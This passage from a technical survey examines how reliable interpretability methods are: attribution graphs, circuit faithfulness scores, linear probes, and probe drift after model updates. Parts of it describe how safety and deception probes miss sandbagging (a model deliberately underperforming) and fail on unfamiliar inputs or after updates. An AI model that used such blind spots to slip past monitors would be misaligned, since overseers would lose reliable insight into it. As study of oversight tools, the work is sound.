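CXPlain's choice of target limits what an overseer can learn from it, because its scores measure how much each feature helped the model to be right. If a misleading word causes a wrong classification, removing the word lowers the loss. Its contribution is therefore negative, which a share between 0 and 1 can't express, so the explanation could omit the word that caused the mistake.

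### Predicting other kinds of quality

An uncertainty score ranks explanations but doesn't guarantee the quality of any of them. Alkhatib, Boström and Johansson (2024), in *Estimating Quality of Approximated Shapley Values Using Conformal Prediction*, apply conformal prediction to fast approximations such as FastSHAP. In its simplest form, the technique would measure how similar each of 99 calibration explanations is to its reference and take the fifth-lowest similarity as a lower limit. A new explanation from the same distribution would meet that limit with at least 95% probability. The limit is the same for every input, so it can't by itself identify which explanations are doubtful.

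Other predictors estimate how stable an explanation will be. Madaan and colleagues built an algorithm that predicts which inputs will get nearly the same explanation on every run, with a precision of 89.2% and a recall of 95.1%. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* describes a method that checks the model's epistemic uncertainty before computing an explanation and withholds the explanation if the uncertainty is high. The table shows the average rank correlation between explanations of clean and noisy inputs as the method withholds more explanations.

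| Share withheld | Dry beans, TreeSHAP | Wine, TreeSHAP | Wine, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.821 | 0.740 | 0.747 |
| 30% | 0.908 | 0.758 | 0.729 |
| 50% | 0.937 | 0.777 | 0.725 |
| 70% | 0.959 | 0.797 | 0.722 |

Withholding explanations helped a lot for dry beans and slightly for wine with TreeSHAP. With LIME, which explained a different model, the remaining wine explanations became slightly less stable. The model's uncertainty varied less between wines than between beans, so it was less useful for separating stable explanations from unstable ones.

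The test mixed inputs with ten levels of noise. More noise raises the model's uncertainty and also changes the explanation, so part of the improvement comes from withholding the noisiest inputs. In a separate comparison at fixed noise levels, explanations were still much less stable for the most uncertain third of inputs.

The same study concluded that uncertainty also separates faithful explanations from unfaithful ones, because removing the top features changed confident predictions more. But confident predictions start further from the decision boundary, so removing almost any features might change them more. Removing random features as a comparison would help settle this.

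*Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues, 2025) trains a classifier, REX, to reject poor explanations. Its inputs are the explanation's feature scores and measurements of its faithfulness and stability. If the quality score REX gives an explanation is below a threshold, the system withholds both the explanation and the prediction.

On five datasets with simulated quality labels, REX had an AUROC between 0.67 and 0.99. These figures probably overstate its performance. An explanation counted as poor if it was among the 10% least faithful or least stable, and REX received those same measurements as inputs, so it could partly predict the labels by learning the cutoff. The labels also depended on rules about which features should matter.

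A harder test used human ratings of 1,050 explanations for a model that predicts whether a soccer shot will score. REX's AUROC fell to 0.64. The model's confidence in its predictions had an AUROC of 0.46, no better than chance, so people did not rate explanations of confident predictions higher than others.

Human ratings also measure plausibility, which can conflict with faithfulness. A predictor trained on them could withhold an explanation that correctly highlights the watermark in the earlier horse example, because raters may think it looks wrong.

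### What a low predicted error leaves open

A predictor that learns errors against a reference method inherits that method's faults. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) lists several faults of Shapley values, including sensitivity to correlated features and misleading scores for some models. On Marques-Silva and Huang's classifier, a fast explainer that reproduced the exact Shapley values would have zero error but would rank an irrelevant input highest.

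The result also depends on which version of Shapley values is the reference. In the earlier example of a model that uses income and ignores savings, one version gives scores of 0.5 and 0, and the other gives 0.25 to each. An explainer that matches the first version exactly has a mean squared error of 0.0625 against the second.

Averaging over features can hide a serious mistake. If an explainer scores 99 words of a 100-word review correctly but its score for the decisive word is off by 0.5, its mean squared error is only 0.0025. That is lower than the average error of the kept half in any of the four tasks above. A reader who cares about the top few words needs a predictor trained on errors in those words.

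The threshold is reliable only for inputs like those used to set it. If a company sets it on short reviews and later explains long ones, the share of explanations above the threshold may change, and so may the error of those below it. A sudden rise in flagged explanations from 20% to 45% would be a warning sign, but a steady 20% is weaker evidence that the threshold still works, because the predictor can fail on unfamiliar inputs and give low scores to poor explanations. Updating the model can cause similar problems, since both the explainer and the predictor learned from the old version. An auditor can check for these failures by regularly recomputing a random sample of the unflagged explanations with the reference method.

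## How much of one prompt's computation a circuit captures

An attribution graph's reliability scores need no reference explanation, because the graph includes the part of the computation that the method failed to explain. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) introduced these scores and the current way of building the graphs.

### Building an attribution graph

Language models consist mainly of attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, and MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), which process information at each position. Individual MLP neurons often respond to many unrelated things, so Ameisen and colleagues train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the MLPs' outputs. Its units are also called features, but they are different from the input features of earlier sections. Only a few hundred of its millions of features are active at each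 position, and many correspond to something a person can name, such as "Texas".

To build a graph for one prompt, the method takes five steps:

1. Replace the MLPs with the transcoder's features.
2. Freeze attention, so that each position draws on the same other positions as in the original model.
3. Add error nodes, which hold the difference between each MLP's true output and the transcoder's version of it.
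4. Calculate the edges. An edge's weight is the source's activation multiplied by the strength of its connection to the target, and the edges into a feature add up to its total input.
5. Prune nodes and edges that have little influence on the output.

With error nodes included, the replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. This match is no evidence for the graph, because error nodes would make even a useless transcoder's output match. Without error nodes, the largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model predicted the same next token (a word or part of a word) as the original on 50% of test prompts.

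### Completeness and replacement

Both scores use each node's influence on the output. The method takes the absolute values of the weights on the edges into each node and scales them to sum to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its scaled edge weights, and a node's influence is the total strength of all paths from it to the output.

Completeness is the share of nodes' inputs, weighted by each node's influence, that comes from features or the prompt's words rather than from error nodes. Replacement is the share of the influence on the output that starts at the prompt's words and passes only through features. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) uses the same definitions.

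Suppose a model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and the graph has only two features. The table shows where each node's input comes from.

| Node | "Dallas" (prompt) | "Texas" feature | "say Austin" feature | Error nodes | Influence on output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" feature | 0.9 | – | – | 0.1 | 0.58 |
| "say Austin" feature | 0 | 0.6 | – | 0.4 | 0.80 |
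| Output "Austin" | 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1 |

The influence of "Texas" is 0.1 directly plus 0.8 × 0.6 through "say Austin", or 0.58. The scores are

completeness = (0.58 × 0.9 + 0.80 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.9) / (0.58 + 0.80 + 1) = 0.80

replacement = 0.58 × 0.9 = 0.52

The other 0.48 of the influence on the output starts at error nodes.

Replacement falls faster than completeness as chains get longer. If a graph is a single chain of five steps and each node gets 10% of its input from errors, completeness is 0.90 but replacement is 0.9⁵, or 0.59.

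For one real prompt, "Examiner interviews are available via", Ameisen and colleagues report a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder. With a separate transcoder for each layer, completeness was similar (0.78), but replacement was only 0.37. Longer paths probably explain the lower replacement score. On another prompt, the average path had 3.7 steps with separate transcoders and 2.3 with the cross-layer one.

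Ameisen and colleagues use the scores to compare transcoders and to flag prompts that the method handles poorly. The companion paper on Claude 3.5 Haiku, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), estimates that the graphs gave the researchers "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This estimate is a judgment of usefulness, so it can't be used to convert a completeness of 0.80 into a probability that a graph is right.

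The scores also depend on how much of the graph is left after pruning, because pruned nodes count as errors. The table shows this for a prompt that asks for an acronym.

| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Readers usually see an even smaller diagram, in which researchers have grouped similar features and left out the uninteresting ones. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately don't score these diagrams, because they often omit parts that are uninteresting but necessary. A high score for the full graph therefore doesn't apply to the diagram.

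### What the scores leave out

Neither score covers how the model computes its attention patterns. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, which Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answers with "(B)", for 1945. The graph traces the answer to a feature for text that follows "(b)". It doesn't explain how the model selected 1945, because that part of the computation ran through attention. Frozen attention creates no error nodes, so the omission doesn't lower either score.

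The labels on features don't affect the scores either. While studying how the model adds 36 and 59, the researchers found that they had labeled a feature as representing any sum ending in 5, when it actually represents a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. Correcting the label doesn't change the graph's completeness.

By default, attribution graphs include only active features. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features, which other features suppress when the model recognizes a name. To explain why the model invented a fact about someone, a researcher needs to know why these features were off, but the graph doesn't show them.

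Finally, a transcoder can reproduce the MLPs' outputs by a different mechanism from the one the model uses. For the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer show Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other over several layers. The cross-layer transcoder hides this process by merging repeated steps into single features. If the original model works this way, the cross-layer transcoder gives the less faithful graph, even though it scores better.

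### Reconstruction error as a warning

Transcoders are close relatives of sparse autoencoders, which rebuild an activation from a small number of active features. For a single activation, a simple measure of what the features miss is

relative error = ‖activation − reconstruction‖² / ‖activation‖²

This takes little computation and no labeled examples, so an analyst can calculate it for every input. (NLAs have a similar score for how well their text rebuilds an activation.)

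Reconstruction error can serve as a warning that a graph is poor. Ameisen and colleagues gave a model a request for malware in scrambled spelling, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. The warning was correct here, but one example doesn't establish how well reconstruction error separates good graphs from bad ones.

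A low error is weaker evidence. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, cite earlier work showing that standard reconstruction metrics can be similar for trained language models and ones with random weights. Accurate reconstruction therefore doesn't establish that the features reflect anything the model learned. It also doesn't determine how complete a graph will be. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, an autoencoder with slightly higher average error per token (0.167 against 0.162) gave better graph scores for whole turns of a conversation.

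### Testing a graph by intervention

A graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. Researchers test it by changing a feature's activation in the original model and comparing the effect with the graph's prediction. In the earlier example of the rigged code tool, a reviewer could suppress the "ends in 91" feature and check whether the model becomes more likely to report 492.

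When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Dallas" features on the Dallas prompt, the "Texas" features weakened and the "say a capital" features stayed largely unchanged, as expected from the graph. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

Predictions can also be slightly off. For 36 + 59, suppressing the "ends in 6" features changed the answer from 95 to 98, as though the model had added 9 to 9 in the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should give 92, but the model answered 91.

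In a broader test, Ameisen and colleagues removed each feature in turn on 20 prompts and measured the effect on later features. A feature's influence in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with its measured effect. The graph was less accurate across more layers, because differences between the two models grew from layer to layer.

Some of these tests are easy to pass. The usual procedure holds the MLPs' outputs at preset values up to a chosen layer, which guarantees that direct effects before that layer match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output. But researchers tend to choose the layer where an intervention has the largest effect, and often push a feature well below zero because removing it changes too little. An effect found this way should be compared with the effects of the same intervention on other features.

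Birardi and Paulo grouped features automatically by concept, then suppressed the features for one US state and amplified those for another. The table shows how often the model's answer changed to the intended target in this task and two others. The random features matched the labeled ones in number and layer, and the influential features matched the labeled ones in total influence.

| Task | Labeled features | Random features | Influential features |
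|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Authors of books | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| First names of painters | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The labels clearly identified features that mattered for capitals and authors, but the evidence for painters is much weaker. Comparing the automatic grouping with a human-made one also suggests that extra completeness may add little. For the Dallas prompt, the automatic grouping had a completeness of 0.83 with 458 features, and the human-made one had 0.70 with 21. The automatic grouping redirected the answer to Austin from 40 of the 49 other states, and the human-made one did so from 38. Both used automatic groupings for the other state, which may have narrowed the gap.

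### Circuits for a single question

In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2026) look for a circuit inside the original model instead of a replacement model. The circuit is a small set of the connections between the model's attention heads and MLPs. To test a circuit, they run the model on the question but give every connection outside the circuit the value it has on a corrupted version of the question, which lacks the key information.

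Their measure, normalized deviation faithfulness (NDF), compares three scores, each of which can be the probability of the correct option minus the average probability of the others:

NDF = 1 − min(|model − circuit| / |model − corrupted|, 1)

If the model scores 0.80 on the question and 0.20 on the corrupted version, and the circuit scores 0.62, then NDF is 1 − 0.18/0.60, or 0.70. An NDF of 1 means the circuit reproduces the model's score exactly.

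The standard discovery method, which estimates each connection's importance from gradients, worked poorly on single questions. Wu and Barez therefore found one circuit for the question and one for each of nine paraphrases, then kept whichever of the ten had the highest NDF on the original question. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, circuits with 1.3% of the connections in a small Llama model had an average NDF of about 0.6. The standard method needed about 52% of the connections to reach the same NDF.

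Choosing the best of ten circuits by NDF and then reporting the same NDF overstates the evidence about mechanism, because some circuits might match the model's score by coincidence. For one question from a simpler task, Wu and Barez found that 66 connections appeared in all ten circuits and in a circuit for the whole task. Each circuit had about 500 connections, so most were not common to all of them.

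They also tested whether circuits with higher NDF are more useful in practice. For 32 sentences on which GPT-2 Small showed strong gender bias, they removed gender-related features found in the circuits with the highest and lowest NDF. The average bias, initially 0.54, fell by 0.063 with the highest-NDF circuit and by 0.011 with the lowest. NDF therefore helped identify the more useful circuit, though using it removed only about 12% of the bias.

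### When the quantity explained is small

A score that divides by a small number can make a modest error look severe. In one of Wu and Barez's examples, the model scored −0.04 on the original question and −0.16 on the corrupted one, while the circuit scored 0.10. The circuit's error of 0.14 on the original question was larger than the gap of 0.12 between the model's two scores, so NDF was 0. With a gap of 0.43, as in another of their examples, the same error would give an NDF of 0.67.

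Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found the same problem with a related measure. A circuit that did well on average sometimes scored extremely poorly on an individual prompt. They attribute these scores mainly to prompts on which the model's own behavior changed little between the normal and corrupted versions, rather than to failures of the circuit.

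The effect is large in Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, which applies circuit tracing to image generators. Each graph explains the input to one feature at one step of generating an image. Before the method discards small contributions, they add up exactly to the quantity explained. The residual measures what is missing afterward:

residual = |quantity explained − sum of contributions| / |quantity explained|

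Across 51 graphs of image features in the generator FLUX.1[schnell], the residual ranged from 0.4% to 28.8%, with a median of 6.5%. In another generator, SD3.5-medium, the median was 42.6%. Much of this increase came from a smaller denominator, the quantity being explained, which was below 2 in 45 of SD3.5-medium's 80 graphs but had a median of about 50 in FLUX.1[schnell]. A missing amount of 1 is 2% of 50 but 50% of 2. Small denominators don't explain the whole increase, since the median residual was still 26.5% in SD3.5-medium's other 35 graphs.

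Interventions in the original models showed a smaller decline. The median rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.69 for the FLUX.1[schnell] graphs and 0.57 for the SD3.5-medium ones, so an overseer who relied on the residual would have overestimated the decline.

A small residual can also overstate how much the features explain, because error nodes count as contributions. In graphs of image features in FLUX.1[schnell], features accounted for 46% of the quantity explained and error nodes for 30%. In graphs of text features, features accounted for 84%, but these graphs were worse at predicting which interventions would matter most (median rank correlation with actual effects of 0.56).

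Mazur and colleagues calculated this correlation separately for each graph, so each value is a reliability estimate for that graph. For image features, it ranged from 0.35 to 0.90. Building and testing one graph typically took 40 minutes on a high-end processor, so this check suits a few important cases better than routine monitoring.

### Variation across prompts and settings

Most research on circuits seeks one circuit for a whole task by averaging each connection's importance over many prompts. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) calculated the exact effect of each connection in GPT-2 Small on individual prompts. The standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts was often about half the mean. With a fast approximation based on gradients, it often exceeded the mean. The average over a task is therefore a poor guide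 to what a connection does on one prompt.

They then resampled the prompts 100 times and compared the resulting circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Two circuits of 20 connections that share 14 have an index of 14/26, or 0.54. The average across models and tasks was 0.56. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if the average index is above 0.8.

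Changing the method's settings had an even larger effect. For a task about comparing years, two settings gave circuits of 28 and 10 connections in a Llama model, with only three connections in common (an index of 0.086). Yet each circuit disagreed with the full model's answer on about 20% of prompts, so this measure of fit could not show which one explained the model better. With circuits this small, a few borderline connections can change the index a lot, and the index ignores how important each connection is.

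Some of the variation between circuits may reflect real differences between prompts. Wu and colleagues introduced a method whose circuits were at least as stable under resampling as the standard method's. But when they looked at individual prompts on subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 Small, the sentence templates fell into two groups whose circuits shared almost no connections. Méloux and colleagues had found an average index of 0.80 after paraphrasing prompts, but they compared circuits averaged over whole datasets, which can hide differences between prompts, and they did not paraphrase the subject-verb task.

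If different phrasings use different circuits, an analyst can't treat disagreement between paraphrases as error. A circuit found on a paraphrase also needs testing on the original prompt, as Wu and Barez do. An attribution graph covers only one prompt, so it avoids prompt sampling, but it still depends on settings such as the type of transcoder.

### Predicting wrong answers from a graph

*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) uses attribution graphs to predict whether a step in a model's written reasoning is wrong. The method, Circuit-based Reasoning Verification, trains a classifier on properties of the graph, such as how many features are active, how densely they are connected and how much influence comes from error nodes. These properties were highly predictive of mistakes, but the patterns differed by type of task, so a classifier trained on one type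 may not work on another.

The classifier predicts whether the model's reasoning is correct, not whether the graph explains that reasoning faithfully. Suppose a model calculates 36 + 59 as 85 because it doesn't carry the 1. A graph that shows the missing carry is a faithful explanation of a wrong answer. An overseer who discarded graphs whenever the classifier predicted a mistake would lose that explanation.

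## Probe scores on familiar and unfamiliar inputs

A probe applies a small classifier directly to an activation, so it takes far less computation than an attribution graph. It also gives a score between 0 and 1 that could serve as a reliability estimate, but whether a score of 0.95 means a 95% chance depends on how the probe was fitted and how closely the input resembles its training data.

### From activation to score

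A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation *h* by a learned weight, adds the results and a constant *b*, and converts the total into a score:

raw value = w·h + b

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−raw value))

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, 2 and 1. If the probe's weights are 1.5 and −0.5 and its constant is −0.5, the raw value is 2 and the score is 0.88.

Logistic regression, the usual way to find a probe's weights, treats the score as a probability during training. But real activations have thousands of numbers, and a probe with more weights than training examples can often separate those examples perfectly. Larger weights then push the training scores closer to 0 and 1, even if the probe makes many mistakes on new examples.

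Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) point out in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* that mapping a raw value to the range from 0 to 1 doesn't make it a calibrated probability. They add that a truthfulness score of 0.5 is ambiguous because it could mean that the model is uncertain about the statement or that the probe can't classify it.

### Recalibration on labeled cases

Platt scaling corrects the scores using labeled cases the probe did not train on. It replaces the raw value with *a* × raw value + *c*, choosing *a* and *c* to fit the labels. Temperature scaling, the method described earlier for image classifiers, only divides the raw value by a constant.

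Suppose a truthfulness probe gives each of 100 labeled statements a raw value of 4, which corresponds to a score of 0.98, but only 73 of them are true. Dividing the raw value by 4 gives 1, which corresponds to a score of 0.73 and matches the fraction of statements that are true. The same division lowers the score for a raw value of 2 from 0.88 to 0.62.

Rescaling with any positive *a* keeps the statements in the same order as their raw values, so the AUROC doesn't change.

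*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto, 2026) describes a probe that judges answers to medical exam questions. On a question about p-values, the probe gave the wrong answer a score of 1.000 and the right answer 0.003. Platt scaling changed these scores to 0.795 and 0.249, which are less extreme but still rank the wrong answer higher.

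Across four language models and four writing styles, Platt scaling reduced the average ECE from 0.341 to 0.135. Only one of the 16 combinations got below 0.05, a common threshold for good calibration. However, each test used only about 100 statements, so even a perfectly calibrated probe would have an ECE of roughly 0.1 by chance. The raw scores were clearly miscalibrated, but these tests can't show how much calibration error remained after scaling.

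### Confidence far from the training data

Recalibration can't fix scores on inputs unlike the labeled cases. In the two-number example, suppose both numbers were usually between −2 and 2 in training. An activation of (6, 1) is well outside that range, but it scores 0.9997, higher than the 0.88 for (2, 1). An activation of (12, 31) is much further away and also scores 0.88, because the changes in its two numbers cancel out. The score depends only on the activation's position along one direction, so it doesn't measure how unusual the activation is.

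Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested probes on statements about invented places, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". Probes trained only on true and false statements often confidently classified these as one or the other. Unusual phrasing can also lead to misplaced confidence. One of Mishra and colleagues' probes gave a score of 0.000 to a correct answer that a drug was "not likely to be the causative agent", apparently because of the negation.

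### New topics, formats and tasks

Mishra and colleagues tested several kinds of input change separately. They took 500 questions from one medical exam dataset, paired each with a right and a wrong answer, and had a language model rewrite them in four styles, from textbook prose to internet slang. Probes trained on the textbook versions had an average AUROC of 0.775 on new textbook-style questions and about 0.10 lower on the other styles. In a separate test, AUROC fell by only 0.03 when the questions came from new medical specialties.

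Probe scores dropped more on other exam datasets, by 0.12 on one and 0.21 on MedMCQA. Rewriting MedMCQA questions in the format of the training questions did not improve the score (0.559 against 0.561). By elimination, the researchers suspect that the drop comes from how MedMCQA's incorrect answer options were written. An overseer would be unlikely to anticipate a difference like that.

The best cutoff changed even when the ranking stayed largely intact. For one model, it was 0.64 on textbook prose, 0.97 on patients' questions and 0.04 on slang. These cutoffs come from small test sets, but the differences are too large to ignore.

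*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) compared probes trained on other deception data with probes trained on the test scenario itself. One scenario was sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms.

| Test scenario | AUROC, trained on other data | AUROC, trained on this scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Insider trading, "confirm" version | 0.874 | 0.936 |
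| Insider trading, "report" version | 0.706 | 0.950 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.869 |

The last column shows that the activations contained the necessary information in every scenario, but the probes trained on other data had learned a direction that didn't generalize.

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, found the same problem when predicting whether a model's answer is correct. Across seven tasks, probes transferred between similar sets of factual questions but mostly failed to transfer among factual questions, biology and arithmetic. Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. A probe trained on six of the tasks did not work well on the seventh.

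Results for high-stakes requests are better. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on synthetic prompts and tested them on six outside datasets, including medical notes and chatbot conversations, with an average AUROC of about 0.92. But GPT-4o labeled both the training and test data, and the researchers discarded ambiguous cases, so performance on ordinary traffic is probably lower. One false alarm came from a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors", and it disappeared when the researchers removed the word "emergency".

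A probe with a high AUROC can also miss many cases when few false alarms are allowed. McKenzie and colleagues' best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes requests at a 1% false-alarm rate. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) reports that a probe for unsafe agent behavior had an AUROC of 0.92 but caught none of 38 unsafe cases at a threshold set for 5% false alarms.

### Distance from the training activations

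A separate calculation can measure how unusual an activation is. The most common choice is the Mahalanobis distance, which *TrustMix* (2026) defines in squared form as

D = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

Here μ is the average training activation and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the numbers in the activations vary and how they vary together. The formula gives more weight to departures from μ in directions where the training data varied little.

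Suppose both numbers in the two-number example average 0, have a standard deviation of 1 and are uncorrelated. *D* is then 5 for (2, 1), 37 for (6, 1) and 1,105 for (12, 31). If the training data is normally distributed, a threshold of 9.2 flags 1% of familiar inputs. It also flags the two distant activations, (6, 1) and (12, 31).

*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) applies the idea to a safety classifier by flagging inputs that are too far from both the average safe input and the average unsafe one. *TrustMix* found that averaging the distance over several layers detects unfamiliar inputs better than using the last layer alone. With more dimensions than training examples, the covariance matrix Σ has no inverse, so the analyst has to simplify it. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) tried one simplification, measuring distance only along the directions where the training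 data varied most.

A large distance doesn't mean that the probe is wrong. As *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026) notes, the distance scores inputs and ignores the probe's direction. Mishra and colleagues also found that dissimilarity was a poor guide to failure. On surface measures, the public's questions on a medical forum differed more from the training questions than MedMCQA did, yet probes on the two larger models did much better on the forum questions (AUROC of 0.70 and 0.68). The study compared texts rather than activations, so this is only indirect evidence against the Mahalanobis distance.

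### Disagreement among probes

An analyst can also train several probes and treat disagreement among them as a warning. The probes need different training examples, layers or designs. Changing only the random seed is not enough for a standard regularized linear probe, because its training has a single best solution.

Even when probes agree, they may share a mistake. *Nothing to Disagree About* (2026) studied ensembles that predict how a simulated environment will change. On unfamiliar actions, their error rose by a factor of 2.6, but their disagreement rose by a factor of only 1.2. Probes trained on similar data could fail in the same way, though these ensembles are not probes of language models.

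Combining probes has had mixed results. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) used an ensemble of probes to decide when a vision-language model should decline to read text in an image. The ensemble was more accurate on new kinds of degraded images than on its original dataset in seven of eight comparisons, though the new images may have been easier to judge. Azizian and colleagues combined 16 small nonlinear probes and found no improvement over a single linear probe on new tasks.

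### Conformal sets

Conformal prediction can turn a probe score into a set of plausible labels. Suppose an analyst has 99 labeled statements and records the probe's score for the correct label of each one, where the score for "false" is 1 minus the score for "true". If the fifth-lowest recorded score is 0.2, the set for a new statement includes every label that scores at least 0.2. If "true" scores 0.7 and "false" scores 0.3, the set includes both labels and doesn't show which is correct. If "true" scores 0.95, the set includes only "true". For new statements like the original 99, the set contains the correct label at least 95% of the time.

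*Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (2025) used a conformal rule with probes that predict a model's final answer before it writes out its reasoning. The probes were confident enough to answer in 37% of cases on average, and their error in those cases was low.

The guarantee doesn't extend to a new task. Azizian and colleagues set thresholds on six tasks so that the probe would accept at most 30% of wrong answers, then tested them on the seventh. They also tried a stricter version designed for multiple tasks. The third column of the table gives the 80th percentile across test tasks and repeated runs.

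| Threshold | Wrong answers accepted, average | Wrong answers accepted, 80th percentile | Correct answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 34% | 69% | 52% |
| Conformal | 25% | 47% | 56% |
| Conformal, multi-task | 9% | 23% | 24% |

The standard method met the target on average but missed it badly on some tasks. The multi-task version was safer but rejected about three-quarters of the correct answers.

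A conformal set that depends only on the probe's score also can't detect an unfamiliar input, because an extreme score always produces a single label. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad added conformal sets to probes for true and false statements, and the probes still confidently misclassified many statements about invented places. Probes with a third class, "neither", did much better, but they were trained on statements about invented things, so the result doesn't show that they would recognize other kinds of unfamiliar input.

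### Passing uncertain cases to a slower reader

A probe can also select which inputs go to a slower classifier. McKenzie and colleagues ranked requests by probe score, sent those closest to the median to a language model, and averaged the two scores. They used the median instead of 0.5 because the probe was poorly calibrated.

Sending the requests the probe was least certain about to a language model usually gave better results for the same computation, or equal results for a half to a third of it. One fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model did as well when it received only the least certain 40% of requests as when it received all of them. No combination beat the strongest language model used alone, and adding a weak 1-billion-parameter model made the results much worse.

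Using the median worked partly because half of the test requests were high-stakes. If only 1% of real requests were high-stakes, the median request would probably be obviously harmless, and the rule would send the wrong cases onward. McKenzie and colleagues do not recommend it for deployment. Any rule based on uncertain scores also misses confident mistakes, which are the main danger on unfamiliar inputs. Also sending onward requests with unusual activations and a small random sample would catch some of these mistakes.

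### Probe drift

A probe can go out of date when the model changes, even if the inputs stay the same. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) continued training small language models while leaving their probes unchanged. The probes fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps.

The information was still present in the new activations. Dingeto ran the same texts through the old and new versions of a model and fitted an affine map (a linear map plus a constant) from the new activations to the old ones. This needed no labels and restored the probes' performance in all nine cases. Rotating the activations recovered only about half of the lost performance. Dingeto also proposes RECAP, which trains the model itself to keep chosen information readable.

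Ordinary updates have smaller effects. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested probes for four properties on two models after 12 kinds of update. Quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower precision, reduced AUROC by 0.05 or more in 2% of cases. Common forms of fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54% of cases. Across all updates, probes for private information degraded this much most often (57% of cases) and probes for refusal least often (8%). Realignment without labels repaired all 111 failures on which Duan tried it.

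A probe can stop working as intended even if its AUROC is unchanged. If an update adds the same amount to every raw value, the ranking stays the same but more harmless prompts cross the threshold. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts and then switched to updated models. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%, yet AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058.

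Realignment often did not fix the threshold. With one type of linear map, the false-alarm rate remained off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 tests. Resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts brought the rate back to its target in all nine comparisons from the first phase of the study, but resetting can't restore a ranking that the update has damaged.

A new prompt can cause a similar problem even when the model is unchanged. In *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026), probes trained under one prompt had F1 scores (a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect) of 0.77 to 0.83 under that prompt and 0.16 to 0.73 under adapted ones. Retraining the probes restored their scores to between 0.74 and 0.80. Padding the original prompt to the length of the adapted ones also lowered scores, so a drop doesn't necessarily mean that the model has changed how it solves the task.

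### Reading a property and using it

Even a correct probe score shows only that the activation contains information about a property, which the model may not use. Gao points out that an activation is computed from the input, so a probe can't extract anything that was not in the full input. A deception probe might give a transcript a high score because the text is about deception, even if the model has no plan to deceive anyone.

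Shifting a model's activation along a probe's direction can test whether that direction affects the output. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad did this just before the last word of statements such as "The city of Riga is in Latvia". They compared the effect on the probability of the correct word with the effect on the probability of a random word. The difference was 0.44 standard deviations for their three-class probe and 0.16 for a simple probe based on class averages.

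Another probe, TTPD, had nearly as large an effect (0.41) but classified statements on new topics poorly. A direction can therefore influence the model without reliably indicating truth. These effects are averages over 48 combinations of model and dataset. To claim that the model used the property in one case, a reviewer would have to repeat the intervention on that prompt and compare its effect with the effects of same-sized shifts in random directions.

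## Confidence scores for activation oracles

Unlike a probe, which measures a property that someone chose in advance, an activation oracle can answer a new question about an activation in plain English, such as whether a model is hiding a secret word. But it returns only text, so an auditor needs another way to judge how much to trust the answer.

### How an oracle receives activations

Most oracles follow the recipe that Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, introduced. The oracle is a copy of the model under study (the target model) plus a small set of extra weights, which training adjusts for reading activations. Asking a question takes three steps:

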